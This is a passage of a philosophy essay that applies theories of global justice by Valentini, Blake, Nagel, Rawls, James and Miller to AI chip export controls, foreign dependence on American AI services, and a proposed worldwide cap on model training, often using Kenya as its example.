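Much of the essay's case is based on countries' dependence on a few suppliers. One company, Nvidia, has about 80% of the market for training chips, and three American companies control roughly 65% of the world's cloud services. Firms also tend to restrict foreign users more than the export rules require. A country that builds its public services on these suppliers could lose them at short notice.

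The essay draws on Valentini's idea of systemic coercion, in which a system of rules limits people's freedom without any single agent doing so. A worker who has to accept a miserable wage can object to the economic rules that left her no better option, though she may have no complaint against the employer, whose offer added to her options. Everyone who upholds those rules shares some responsibility for them. Similarly, a ministry in Nairobi might have no complaint against any one cloud company, but it could object to a system in which export rules, patents and cautious suppliers together leave it almost no choice.

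A system easily counts as coercive in this sense. Valentini says it qualifies if some people would be freer under a plausible alternative. She accepts that even a democracy qualifies when the alternative is a dictatorship, because the would-be dictator would be freer. The Cairo Review's essay describes coercing others, "even by inaction", as a wrong. Valentini makes the weaker claim that coercive rules have to pass a test of justice, which some of them will pass.

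Dependence also isn't enough by itself. It becomes coercion only when one party demands something in return for not withdrawing what the other relies on. In the essay's example from the war in Ukraine, Elon Musk described the country's dependence on his company's satellite service when he said its "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". The essay adds that the United States has reportedly used this dependence as leverage in negotiations, which would be coercion because it attaches a demand to the threat of losing the service.

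Some philosophers would say the man is already less free. On the theory of freedom as non-domination, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could stop being kind. Valentini leaves room for this theory. Yet someone who offers a useful service usually gives people more options, even if he can withdraw it later, and it would be strange to say that American companies coerce Kenyans by selling them a good chatbot.

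It is much more plausible that dependence amounts to coercion when the government that can cut off a service also stops people from building a substitute. A Kenyan ministry that could buy processors and run an open-weight model would have an alternative if Washington threatened to cut off its service. If chip controls removed that alternative, they would limit Kenyan freedom in a way that mere reliance on a foreign company doesn't. This would depend on how good the other substitutes were, and the Ugandan developers who moved from Alibaba's models to Google's had at least two to choose from.

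### Orders to companies in other countries

The United States applies its export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose it went further and told a data-center company in Malaysia to stop renting processors to a Kenyan lab or face heavy fines and lose its own chip supply. This would be a command backed by a threat, which is coercion even under the narrowest definition.

Statists have faced this kind of case before, because every state uses force against foreigners at its borders. The main objection to Blake in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007) is that if coercion triggers duties of equality, and border guards coerce migrants, then states owe migrants more than Blake admits. Blake answers that different kinds of coercion need different kinds of justification. Abizadeh then examines what the difference might be.

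Perhaps only domestic law deeply affects a person's prospects. Abizadeh replies that people sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross borders because borders affect their prospects so much. The Malaysian order seems milder than a border in this respect, since it would close off one line of business, while a border can determine where someone lives, works and goes to school.

Another argument is that states coerce their own residents through law but deal with foreigners largely by executive decision. Abizadeh finds this perverse, since a government could then escape its duties by coercing people without the restraint of law. In AI policy, the Diffusion Rule was a published regulation, while the June 2026 order came in a letter. If only coercion through a proper legal system created duties to foreigners, the government would have owed them less under the letter than under the regulation,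 which seems backwards.

A third candidate is private law, such as the law of property and contract, which sets the terms on which people produce and exchange things. But border control also sets such terms for migrant workers, and so does an order about who may rent processors to whom. Blake could reply that domestic law covers nearly all of economic life and the Malaysian order very little of it. That seems right, and it is a good reason to think that the order creates a smaller duty, but not that it creates none.

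Blake's argument also has a logical gap. Abizadeh notes that the argument shows at most that state coercion is enough to create duties of equality. To conclude that foreigners are not owed these duties, Blake needs the further premise that nothing else could create them.

Nagel answers the problem of borders differently. In a passage that Abizadeh quotes, he says of immigration rules and foreigners: "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required." The philosopher A. J. Julius objected that this view rewards rulers who claim no authority over the people they coerce. A tyrant would owe his subjects justice if he asked for their loyalty, but not if he just pointed guns at them. Valentini similarly argues that a highwayman's robberies surely need justifying, even though he doesn't rob people in their own name.

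Nagel's defenders reply that the problem doesn't arise in the cases Julius has in mind, because states that coerce people, including tyrannies, also claim that those people have a duty to obey. Nagel himself said that even colonial governments ruled, in a sense, in the name of the colonised, because they expected them to uphold the laws. This reply is fair when applied to actual tyrants, who run courts, collect taxes and punish disloyalty, and so can hardly say that they never asked for acceptance. But the theory still has the odd implication that a ruler who honestly gave up all claim to authority would have less to answer for.

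The defenders also say that border control is different, because nobody asks the people turned away to accept it. Miklosi replies that states claim a right to control their borders, recognise the same right in other states, and expect would-be migrants to respect it. If so, everyone on earth is under a system of borders that claims authority over them, and can ask for its justification.

The Malaysian order fits Miklosi's description well. If an executive in Kuala Lumpur secretly kept renting processors to the Kenyan lab, Washington would call him a criminal, not just a man who had made a risky business decision. It would be claiming that he ought to have obeyed, but not that Malaysians had any part in making the rule. Someone who thinks the claim to obedience is enough should conclude that Washington owes him a justification. Someone who thinks people must also count as the rule's authors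 can deny it. Even if the claim to obedience is enough, Nagel's defenders would resist, because they hold that authority across borders doesn't bring principles of economic distribution with it.

A state may justify a restriction to foreigners by giving them a say in the decision. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, argues that foreigners who are subject to a state's border controls should have a right to participate democratically in making them. David Miller rejects this, partly because he disagrees about what counts as coercion. If Abizadeh's principle extended to export rules, the Malaysian company's owners and workers could demand a say in US rules, even if they were already richer than most Americans.

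Washington hasn't ordered the Kenyan lab to do anything, so in that respect the lab's claim is weaker than the Malaysian company's. But the lab loses its computing power, while the company may find another customer. A theory based only on who receives the command would give the stronger claim to the party that loses less. Valentini's definition handles this case better because it also counts foreseeable limits on the lab's freedom.

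### A worldwide cap backed by sanctions

The training cap that Aaron Scher and colleagues propose would apply to everyone. Suppose participating countries also cut off trade with any country that refused to join. Kenya's government would sign, and a defender of the cap could say that Kenya had agreed to it. Statists often describe international bodies such as the World Trade Organization this way, as voluntary associations of states.

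Valentini's discussion of the WTO shows why that description is inadequate. A poor country is better off joining than staying outside, so the invitation to join doesn't coerce it. But staying outside is so disadvantageous only because the WTO's rules have become the standard almost everywhere. One should therefore compare the existing rules with different rules, or with none, and ask who would be freer under each. The training cap would be a clearer case, because its members would have deliberately created the disadvantage of staying out.

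How much this matters to Blake depends on whom the cap coerces. If the members threaten Kenya, and Kenya then passes its own law against large training runs, the Kenyan state coerces Kenyan engineers and owes them the fuller justification. The other members would owe something for the pressure they put on Kenya. According to Sangiovanni, a state that wrongly coerces another in Blake's sense has to compensate or otherwise make up for the damage to the autonomy of the other state's citizens. If instead an international agency could inspect a lab in Nairobi and fine its staff, it would coerce individuals directly, as a state does. But it would govern only one activity, and Blake's argument for full equality relies on law that governs nearly everything.

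For Nagel, the agency's authority would matter most. An agency that claimed to act for humanity and told engineers everywhere they had a duty to obey would come much closer to meeting his conditions for duties of equality than a chip control does. If it also told them that they were its joint authors, he would find it hard to deny that they were owed a justification for the inequalities the cap preserved. A treaty that governments enforced separately, each in its own citizens' name, would probably not change his conclusion.

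Reciprocity makes the best case for stronger duties under a cap. If the cap prevented a disaster, everyone would share the protection, and it would work only as long as people everywhere complied. A Kenyan lab that gave up a promising training run would be helping to keep people in Ohio safe. Safety from catastrophe is surely among the goods that people need in order to follow a plan of life, and on Sangiovanni's principle those who help to provide such a good are entitled to a fair return. (If the danger turned out to be imaginary, this argument would fail, because nobody would have received anything.)

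The return wouldn't have to be an equal share of the world's income. An agency with one task does much less than a state, and in Sangiovanni's scheme it is probably closer to the European Union, or even below it. But the return could include cheap access to the models that the cap left under a few countries' control, a share of the profits from them and a vote on when to raise the limit. Humanitarian duties alone would require none of these once Kenyans had enough to live on.

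On statist premises, a rule that treats everyone alike can create heavier duties to foreigners than a rule that singles countries out. Kenyans have no part in making a chip control that excludes them, and it doesn't make them partners in a shared project, so the United States may owe them little more than before unless the control threatens their basic needs. If a cap includes Kenyans, they contribute to it and can ask for something in return. A government that wanted to owe foreigners as little as possible would therefore have a reason to exclude them.

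## Fairness between societies: Rawls on peoples and James on trading countries

Cosmopolitans and statists disagree about what Americans owe to Kenyans, but both begin with individuals. The philosophers John Rawls and Aaron James instead first ask what societies owe one another.

### Rawls's second original position

Rawls rejected Beitz's proposal to put everyone on earth behind a single veil of ignorance. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he instead used the original position a second time, with parties who represent peoples and choose rules for how peoples treat one another. Behind the veil, the parties don't know the size of their people's territory or population, or its relative strength, natural resources or level of economic development. They do know that their society has enough to sustain a constitutional democracy.

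Rawls uses "people" in a narrower sense than a group with a shared culture. Each of his peoples has a territory and a government, so the Kurds wouldn't count as one. His peoples also differ from states that pursue only wealth and power, because a just people wants respect from others and willingly gives them the same respect.

Rawls runs the thought experiment once for liberal peoples and again for "decent" ones, which aren't democracies but honour human rights and consult their members. He concludes that both would accept the same eight principles. Five of them bear on AI restrictions:

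1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
2. They are equal, and no agreement binds a people that isn't a party to it.
3. They may not intervene in one another's affairs.
4. They may go to war in self-defence but for no other reason.
5. They must help peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

The list includes nothing like the difference principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the parties know their peoples have enough to be well ordered, and peoples need no more than that.

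They would also reject the utilitarian rule, because Rawls thinks no people would let another people's gains outweigh its own hardship. In the example of L and S, L gained 10.1 units of well-being from the restriction and S lost 1.2, for a total gain of 8.9. A representative who might turn out to speak for S wouldn't accept a rule that justified S's loss by L's larger gain.

### Two societies that choose differently

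The fifth principle is the duty of assistance. Rawls calls a society "burdened" if it lacks the political traditions, the know-how and, often, the material and technological resources to govern itself well. Other peoples must help it until it can manage its own affairs under just or decent institutions. Then the duty ends, even if the society is still fairly poor. Rawls doubted that money alone would achieve much, because he thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture. He contrasted Japan, which did well with few resources, with Argentina, which has struggled despite having many.

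Rawls defends the cut-off with an example. Two liberal or decent countries have the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. He thinks it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, but a global principle of equality without a cut-off would require payments for as long as the gap lasted.

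If the second country also voted to industrialise, but the first forbade anyone to sell it the machines, the gap after 35 years would be the same. Rawls's reason for accepting the gap would no longer apply, because he assumed that both peoples were free, responsible and able to make their own decisions. Here the second country would be living with a decision the first had made for it.

On Rawls's view, the blocked country still wouldn't have a claim to equal wealth, but it could object to the ban and perhaps ask for compensation for whatever part of the gap the ban caused. Rawls leaves room for this when he says that peoples should correct the unjustified distributive effects of their cooperative organisations. Japan could do well with little oil of its own because other countries sold it oil, so his point about political culture doesn't excuse the ban either.

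Kenya is somewhere between the two versions. Kenyans haven't chosen leisure over data centers, but a chip ban would close off one industry and leave them free to build others. If they could grow just as fast by making clothes or medicines, Rawls's original example would still mostly apply. If every industry came to depend on AI, a ban on chips would be much more like a ban on machines.

### A training cap and a chip ban behind the veil

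In Rawls's original position, parties considering a worldwide cap on training like the one Aaron Scher and colleagues propose would not know whether their own people has a company that trains frontier models. Security is among a people's fundamental interests, so they would all have a reason to accept the cap if the danger is real. But any of them might represent a people without a model of its own, so they would probably ask for secure access to the finished models and a vote on when to change the limit. They needn't demand identical positions, because Rawls lets larger peoples contribute more to a joint organisation than smaller ones and take proportionate returns.

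A cap that the United States and China wrote and imposed on everyone else would violate the second principle, whatever limit it set. Self-defence might justify stopping a training run in a country that hadn't joined if the run seriously threatened other peoples, but not if it threatened only the profits of companies in member countries.

It is harder to say which principle a unilateral chip ban would break. Refusing to sell something isn't normally intervention, and the country that can't buy it remains legally independent. Self-defence easily justifies a ban on sales to an aggressor, but to justify a ban on sales to Kenya, for example, on the same ground, the seller would have to show that chips sold there are likely to reach somebody dangerous.

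Rawls's remarks on trade give Kenya a better argument. He thinks peoples who didn't know the size of their own economy would agree to a free and competitive market, but he assumes that the larger and wealthier nations won't try to monopolise it or form a cartel. A ban designed to preserve one country's lead in AI violates that assumption, while a ban designed to keep chips from a weapons programme doesn't. Both bans could have the same wording, so one would need other evidence of their purpose, such as whether the government exempts purchases too small to be dangerous.

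Rawls objects to inequality between peoples when it has unjust effects on their relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gap so deep that some peoples no longer count as equals when they negotiate treaties. AI could produce such a gap. A government whose hospitals and tax office run on another country's models will be careful about what it says in talks on fishing rights, military bases or the training cap itself.

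Rawls would think this unlikely among well-ordered peoples, because even poor ones would have sound institutions and be content with their position. That seems too optimistic here, since an efficient ministry that has moved all its work onto a foreign model may be more exposed than a disorganized one that still uses paper.

### Poor people inside well-ordered peoples

Rawls describes two societies that are both internally just, although the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. If a transfer between the societies could help the poorer group without making either society unjust, Rawls's theory is indifferent to whether it happens. Cosmopolitans consider this a serious fault, because the people the transfer would help had no part in drawing the border.

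Some of them may have had no part in their country's policies either. The grandchildren in the leisurely society, for example, didn't vote for leisure. Decent peoples needn't hold democratic elections, so their members can become poor through decisions they had no part in, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls takes an argument for tolerating illiberal beliefs inside a liberal society and applies it to illiberal governments. Audard describes a complaint that the theory is "almost anti-individualistic".

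Rawls replies that every people in good standing must honour human rights, which guarantee each person a minimum of security and subsistence. Once that minimum is met, he thinks outsiders should respect what a people decides about saving, schooling and population, even if those decisions leave it poorer. In his view, correcting the results would mean treating its decisions as mistakes. He adds that individuals benefit from belonging to a society that runs its own affairs.

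This reply is fairly good when a people made the decision itself. It doesn't answer the farmer near Kitale if another country's commerce department made the decision that left her poorer, and it is a weak answer to a villager whose rulers consulted her and then ignored her.

Burdened societies have a further complaint because, according to *The Incoherence between Rawls’s Theories of Justice*, only well-ordered peoples have representatives in the second original position. If Malawi is a burdened society, it has no representative when the others decide how much help it should get, and the parties know they won't turn out to be Malawi.

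### James on trade as a practice among countries

Rawls sees no reason to narrow the gaps in wealth between peoples once each can manage its own affairs. James does, at least for wealth that comes from trade. In *Fairness in Practice*, James (2012) argues that the world economy is a social practice with its own standards of fairness, which apply in addition to any humanitarian duties.

The participants in this practice are countries, and each takes a risk by relying on foreign markets to raise its national income. *Fairness in Practice* (2014), a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs, explains that James compares this risk to the Stag Hunt, a game named after an example of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. Countries that depend on each other's markets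 have already trusted one another, and James thinks this would create duties of fairness even without a World Trade Organization (WTO).

He starts from equal shares because countries produce the gains from trade together, have equal status and an equal interest in gaining, and have no prior claim to a larger part. He arrives at three principles:

1. Collective Due Care: trade must not leave anyone with worse life prospects than they would have had in a society closed to trade. Governments can ensure this with temporary trade barriers, compensation or social insurance.
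2. International Relative Gains: countries share the gains equally, unless larger gains go to poor countries. The shares are also adjusted for national endowments, such as population and natural resources.
3. Domestic Relative Gains: the citizens of each country share its gains equally, unless there is a special reason for some to have more.

Apart from Due Care's protection for individuals, the theory therefore divides the gains from trade first among countries and then among the people in each. Suppose trade between a country of 10 people and a country of 40 produces gains of $100 a day. On the reading in Ethics & International Affairs, the second principle requires equal increases in income per head, so the countries get $20 and $80. The third principle then gives everyone $2.

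A cosmopolitan who simply divided the $100 among 50 people would get the same result. The difference appears when a government cheats. If the larger country's president keeps the $80, the smaller country has still met its obligation under the second principle, though a cosmopolitan wouldn't be satisfied. (The two theories can also differ over endowments, and over wealth that doesn't come from trade, which James's principles leave alone.)

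According to the review of *Fairness in Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, James refuses to apply the equal split directly to individuals because that would revise the practice instead of interpreting it. He says international law and economic theory treat trade as something nations do. The reviewer finds this method vague, because the people who run a practice often disagree about its purpose. Such disagreement is serious for chips, because American officials could say that the purpose of selling advanced processors is now security rather than mutual enrichment. If a country's duties depend on the purpose of the practice, it might escape some of them by changing that purpose.

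### Export controls and the level playing field

The Cairo Review's essay on chip controls borrows an argument James makes about patents. Strict patent rules may be fair among rich countries, because they stop companies from profiting from their competitors' research without paying for it. But imposing the same rules on a developing country can deny it a fair share of the gains from trade. James concludes that the playing field is level only when those gains are divided fairly, so poor countries should be free to use some patented ideas. The essay argues that chip controls can likewise be unfair to developing countries, even when the controls are aimed at China.

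The comparison works better for models than for chips. A Kenyan company can use an idea or a copy of a model's weights without leaving less for anyone else, but a processor in Nairobi isn't available in Ohio. Another of James's arguments fits chips well. In *Fortune and Fairness in Global Economic Life*, James (2017) criticises the trade system for enforcing "static" free trade when several countries have succeeded with "dynamic" policies. Kenya may be better at growing roses than at running data centers, so under a static policy it would sell roses and buy AI. A dynamic policy could let it build up an industry it isn't yet good at, and rich countries would have to accept some losses. A chip control could stop Kenya from trying to build that industry.

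Equal treatment isn't always fair in trade, so the Diffusion Rule wasn't necessarily fair to Kenya just because it gave Kenya the same terms as most other countries outside the favoured 18. Christensen argues against the ideal that every member of the trade system should receive and offer uniform treatment, and defends special treatment for poor countries.

Due Care is much less useful to Kenyans. Even under a strict chip control, the farmer near Kitale is probably far better off than if Kenya had closed itself to trade around the time she was born, in which case she might never have owned a phone. She would therefore have no complaint under the principle.

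Christian Barry (2014), in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, makes a similar point with the example of a Mexican maize farmer who lived decently while Mexico was partly open to trade but struggles to make ends meet after the North American Free Trade Agreement. Under Due Care, he has not been harmed if a completely closed Mexico would have been even worse for him. Barry finds this implausible, and also doubts that anyone could estimate how people would have fared in a closed Mexico.

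In *Reply to critics*, James (2014) says his theory can allow several conceptions of harm. If one of them counts people as harmed when they are worse off after a restriction than before it, a developer in Nairobi whose app stopped working in June 2026 would have a complaint after all.

A chip company that lost sales to the same kind of order would have more trouble claiming unfair treatment. James holds that the claims of private parties in trade derive from the claims of states, because states decide who may trade with whom across borders. On his view, Kenya can demand fair terms from Washington, but Nvidia and its would-be customer in Nairobi can't do so on their own account.

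American officials answer that the controls are a security measure, not a trade policy. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, they argue that AI has military uses and that a lead of a few years may give the United States time to develop it safely. The essay responds that the controls may not work, since Nvidia designed the H20 chip specifically to comply with them. It also warns that security can be a convenient excuse for protectionism.

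*Global economic fairness* distinguishes moral issues that arise within the economy from issues, such as poverty and human rights, that would matter however the economy was organised. National security seems to belong with the second group. But even a restriction imposed for genuine security reasons can affect what happens within the economy. Other countries may have no complaint when a country stops trading with them to protect itself, but they can complain if it also keeps gains that they helped to produce.

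A chip control shifts some of the gains from trade away from Kenya if data-center business moves from Nairobi to the exempted countries. The most sensible view seems to be that security can justify the restriction, but fairness in trade still matters in deciding who should bear the losses. The United States could then keep a control it needed, but it would owe Kenya compensation, such as cheap computing power from American data centers.

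Sometimes an outside reason might override the whole practice. James accepts that the global economy may be unjustifiable if countries can't make it both fair and environmentally sustainable. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently grave danger from AI could justify ending the trade in advanced chips, but only if other measures couldn't prevent that danger.

### Endowments and the limits of a theory of trade

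James lets countries keep the extra gains that come from their endowments, which he defines as factors that trade didn't create. He counts the level of technological development as an endowment, so an American official could say that nobody else can claim a share of the income from the country's lead in AI. But American AI companies depend on chips from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Netherlands. Much of the lead is therefore a product of trade, and at least part of the income from it should count as a gain to share.

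*Egalitarian Trade Justice* objects to the exception itself. A good climate or rich mineral deposits are a matter of luck, like mathematical talent, and Rawls didn't think talented people were entitled to everything their talents could earn. James replies that personal talents are largely products of social cooperation, whereas national endowments exist before trade. That distinction is doubtful for AI, which depends so heavily on other countries.

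*Critical Fairness in Practice* (Risse and Wollner 2013) doubts that a closed economy can serve as the benchmark for dividing the gains from trade, and it criticises theories of justice that look only at trade. AI gives the second criticism some support. A Ugandan developer who downloads an open-weight model for free isn't trading with anyone in the usual sense. If chip controls led Chinese companies to publish fewer models, an account of the gains from trade might not include her loss.

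### Poor countries that compete with each other

Helping poor countries build new industries can leave some of them worse off. *Egalitarian Trade Justice* shows this with four countries that share total gains of 12. Rich countries give up any gains above an equal share of 3 for redistribution, but poor countries keep whatever they earn. Poor countries get help with new industries only in the last two rows.

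| | A (poor) | B (poor) | C (rich) | D (rich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, from the market | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| No help, after redistribution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With help, from the market | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| With help, after redistribution | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Only B makes good use of the help. A ends up with 2 instead of 3, because some of the gains it would have received from rich countries have gone to B. *Egalitarian Trade Justice* proposes taking another 0.5 from each rich country, which brings A back to 3. This follows one reading of James's second principle, and he may have meant something more generous.

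Ó Laoghaire and Wells (2022) argue in *Trade Justice and the Least-Developed Countries* that such conflicts are common and that philosophers have neglected them. The UN's list of least developed countries then had 46 members, with over 13% of the world's people and about 1% of its trade. The list includes Malawi, Uganda and Sierra Leone but not Kenya. James's book mentions developing countries almost two hundred times and the least developed ones fewer than ten times.

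The distinction matters because industries cluster. A factory benefits from having suppliers, skilled workers and a good port nearby, so low wages may not be enough to attract it. Ó Laoghaire and Wells report that manufacturers began leaving Europe and North America for Asia in large numbers only when wages differed about fortyfold. By the time of their article, just six countries had left the UN list since 1971, although the rest had long been able to sell duty-free to several of the largest rich markets.

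Data centers and software companies cluster too. If the United States exempted all developing countries from its chip controls, new investment would probably go to countries such as Malaysia, India and perhaps Kenya, which already have engineers and a better electricity supply than Malawi. Malawi would have the same legal right to buy chips but might not get any data centers.

Ó Laoghaire and Wells want rich countries to buy a minimum share of their imports, perhaps 5%, from the least developed countries, not counting oil and minerals. The richest and largest developing countries would have smaller obligations of the same kind. Some of the trade would come at the expense of other poor countries, which may contain more poor people in total. They reply that extra income does more good where poverty is deepest, that developing countries have other advantages, and that even a well-meaning government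 in Malawi couldn't secure a decent standard of living by itself.

They also reject the complaint that a quota would tilt the playing field, because governments write the rules of world trade rather than referee it, and may change them for a good reason. Football did this in the 1990s when it restricted passes back to the goalkeeper to discourage time-wasting. If they are right, the Cairo Review's essay needs to show more than that chip controls favour some countries, because it also matters which countries they favour.

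A quota on chips would do little for countries that can't yet power a large data center. A closer equivalent for AI would require companies in rich countries to buy some of their data labelling from the least developed countries, although AI might automate the work before an industry could form. Ó Laoghaire and Wells care about states only for the sake of the people who live in them, but their quota sorts people by country, so it could move a labelling job from Nairobi to Lilongwe even if the worker in Nairobi was poorer.

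## Nationalism: duties to compatriots and claims to national self-rule

In philosophy, nationalism is the view that nations have moral weight, that their members owe one another special duties, and that nations may claim to rule themselves. Nationalists think that belonging to a nation matters in itself, whereas someone who thinks borders matter only as a way of reaching people would see little sense in a quota that moves a data-labelling job from Nairobi to Lilongwe. Nationalism doesn't require hostility to foreigners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nationalists accept some notion of global justice, but think that the right principles within a nation may not be right for the whole world.

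Political debate about AI often conflates two nationalist claims. The first is that a nation may favour its own members, as when an American senator wants the best chips to go to American companies first. The second is that a nation may shape its own future, as when a Kenyan minister wants Kenya to develop its own AI. One can accept either claim without the other, and they can conflict, since the senator's policy may leave Kenya without chips. The philosopher David Miller accepts both, within limits.

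### Special duties among compatriots

Miller compares nations with friendships. Seven (2017), in *David Miller's Nationalism*, sets out Miller's three conditions for a relationship to create special duties: it must be valuable for its own sake, duties must be an essential part of it, and it must not be inherently unjust. Friendship meets all three. People value their friends for more than favours, and someone who never helped a friend in trouble would hardly be a friend. A criminal gang fails the third condition, even if its members are loyal to each other.

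Miller thinks nations pass the test too. Their members believe they belong together because of a shared history, homeland and public culture, and they act together. A woman in Mombasa whose taxes help pay for a clinic in Kitale probably doesn't work out whether she will get her money back. She may support the clinic more readily because she thinks of the patients as fellow Kenyans.

Seven contrasts this with the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that borders are useful for matching each person to a protector. On this view, states are like lifeguards who each watch one stretch of beach. If one lifeguard faints, the others should take over. For Miller, the duty comes from the relationship itself, so another state can't simply step into Kenya's place.

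Favouring compatriots is compatible with believing that everyone matters equally. Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, gives the example of a missing child. Her disappearance is equally bad whoever she is, and the police should search just as hard in every case. But her father has a reason to spend all his time looking for her, and people from her village have more reason to join the search than they would for a child from elsewhere.

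Holtug (2011) criticises Miller's view in *The cosmopolitan strikes back*. One of his examples, which is hard to dismiss, is that if two children are in danger and a rescuer can save only one, it would be obscene to ask their nationalities first. Miller replies in his own paper, *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, that a Swede who pulls a fellow Swede out of the water first is acting on a commitment he would expect the other man to honour too, rather than rewarding a shared taste in food.

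That explains how nationality could be a reason, but many people will still think the choice is wrong, perhaps because a drowning child's need is too urgent for anything else to count. The reply is more convincing for ordinary public spending. If the US government paid for AI tutors in Ohio before paying for any in Kenya, few people would call that obscene.

### Refusing to help and getting in the way

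Miller sets three limits on partiality. A nation must respect basic human rights everywhere, must not exploit vulnerable communities or individuals, and must help give all communities the opportunity for self-determination and social justice.

How much a nation may favour its members depends on the duty. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, allows no favouritism in the duty not to violate basic rights. A government may not poison a river that foreigners drink from, even if this would save its own citizens a lot of money. But a nation may give its own members more weight when it provides help, and its duty to outsiders is fairly weak if somebody else was supposed to help them and didn't. Miller (2008), in *National responsibility and global justice*, accepts that this can leave a "justice gap", because a nation might not be able to meet every global claim and still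 treat its own members justly.

Critics have found this part of the theory unstable. Valentini (2009), in *Social liberal or cosmopolitan?*, imagines that Anthony has made Mary destitute and refuses to make up for it. On Miller's view, Anthony owes her justice, while a bystander owes her only humanitarian help. Yet Miller also calls the fulfilment of basic human rights a requirement of justice, and it seems strange that Anthony's refusal should weaken Mary's claim on the bystander. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) adds that Miller leaves the strength of positive duties to foreigners unclear. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether foreigners owe justice or only humanitarian help to a Kenyan pupil whose own government has wasted the school budget.

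The distinction between refusing help and obstructing someone is clearer. If a woman who has climbed out of a pit keeps her rope to herself, she refuses to help the man still at the bottom, but if she cuts a rope that somebody else has lowered, she obstructs him. Similarly, the US government would be refusing help if it declined to give processors to a Kenyan university, but it obstructs the university when it forbids a willing company to sell them.

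Not every obstruction breaches the strict duty, however, because that duty protects basic rights, and nobody has a basic right to the newest processor. Miller would presumably judge most chip bans by his other limits. He says that one nation's decisions may not deprive others of self-determination, for example by creating global economic conditions in which the need to survive dictates almost all their choices. The Diffusion Rule wouldn't have done that to Kenya, but a ban that covered even small purchases might do so if every hospital, bank and tax office ran on AI.

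Limits on access can be of either kind. Suppose that an American agency built a model for finding flaws in hospital software and gave it to American hospitals first. It would be favouring its own members in giving help, which Miller allows. The order of June 2026 was different because Anthropic had been serving foreigners and the government stopped it. If a clinic in Kisumu had been using Fable 5 to check prescriptions, its patients' safety could have come under the strict duty. American officials would then have owed them as much care as patients in Ohio, perhaps in the form of a month's notice. (In such a short interruption, the actual damage was probably small.)

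A training cap obstructs everyone, including citizens of the countries that impose it, so it is hard to call it favouritism. The duty not to harm may even require a cap. If a training run in California put people in Kenya in serious danger, the United States couldn't defend it by citing the benefits to Americans, because the strict duty forbids that trade.

Valuing self-rule is also compatible with a cap. Miller thinks it may justify transferring some powers from states to international bodies. But he also thinks that negotiations are fair only if the parties have roughly the same amount at stake in whether the talks succeed. Unless the danger were so great that failure would be a disaster for everyone, the United States could walk away from talks on a cap and keep its lead, while Kenya would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

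The minimum that people are owed can also change. Holtug imagines a society that discovers vitamins that let people live for 400 years and refuses to share them, though it easily could. Miller answers that such a discovery would change what counts as a decent human life on both sides of the border, and so raise the minimum. A somewhat better chatbot wouldn't raise it, but if AI doctors one day made it normal to survive most cancers, a government that kept this technology from foreigners could no longer say that they already had enough.

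Whether a country may favour its own citizens also depends on whether it owns what it is distributing. A father may spend his own salary on his children, but not his neighbour's. Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, argues that political boundaries can't mark the limits of distributive justice when the justice of those boundaries is itself in question. Similarly, giving Americans priority for chips assumes that the United States is entitled to decide who gets them. This is less obvious when other countries do so much of the work of making the chips.

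### No common measure of advantage

Miller argues that justice does not require equal opportunities for every person on earth, partly because nobody can say what equal opportunities would mean in a world of many cultures. If justice did require them, Kenya and every other nation would have little room to shape their own technology.

He imagines two villages, one with a football pitch and the other with a tennis court. Nobody would call that unjust, because both are sports facilities. Then he gives the first village a school and the second a church. Most people would say the villagers' opportunities are unequal, and that having a church doesn't make up for having no school. People can tell the two cases apart because they share an understanding of what these things are for, but people in different countries may not share one. If Icelanders have better schools and the Portuguese have better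 beaches, there may be no answer to who is better off overall.

The example applies to the guarantee of cheap AI services that a cosmopolitan might accept in place of a Kenyan AI industry. That exchange assumes that using AI can substitute for building it, as tennis can for football. Kenyans might think the two are as different as a church and a school. On Miller's view, whether one can replace the other depends on how Kenyans understand them, so officials in Washington can't settle the question by adding up benefits.

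Holtug replied that multicultural societies face the same problem at home, and suggested comparing people's welfare instead of their goods. Miller answered that a nation needs agreement only on particular questions, such as what counts as health care, and can settle these through its own politics. He also doubts that comparing welfare would help. In a 2007 survey, 76% of Mexicans and 65% of Americans reported high satisfaction with their lives, although American incomes were about four times higher. Someone who wanted to equalise satisfaction would therefore have no reason to send money to Mexico.

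*In Defence of Global Egalitarianism* objects that Miller treats cultural understandings as the only legitimate way to identify an advantage, which global egalitarians nearly always deny. Even on his own terms, the argument has limited reach. He accepts that it may be possible to show that a typical citizen of Niger has fewer opportunities than a typical citizen of France on every basic dimension. The same may be true of a pupil in a village without electricity and a pupil in Ohio. So the argument is a good reason to reject a rule of equal AI for everyone, but it doesn't stop anyone from recognising the worst gaps. (Miller would ask whether the trouble in such cases is inequality or plain deprivation.)

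### Responsibility for being late

Miller's other objection resembles Rawls's argument about the industrious and the leisurely society, but he adds that nations never reach a point where they can start afresh. A government could in theory give every 18-year-old the same grant, whatever their parents had done, but people are born into nations every day. If one nation chooses growth and another protects its environment, those who grow up over the next 30 years will have unequal chances before anyone corrects the difference. Miller concludes that lasting equality would require a central authority to make every decision that significantly affects people's opportunities, which would end self-rule.

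That follows only if equality has to be complete all the time. A modest international tax could narrow the gaps and still leave nations most of their choices, much as inheritance taxes do for families. Barry and Valentini also conclude that such criticisms don't refute global egalitarianism, though they don't offer a full case for it.

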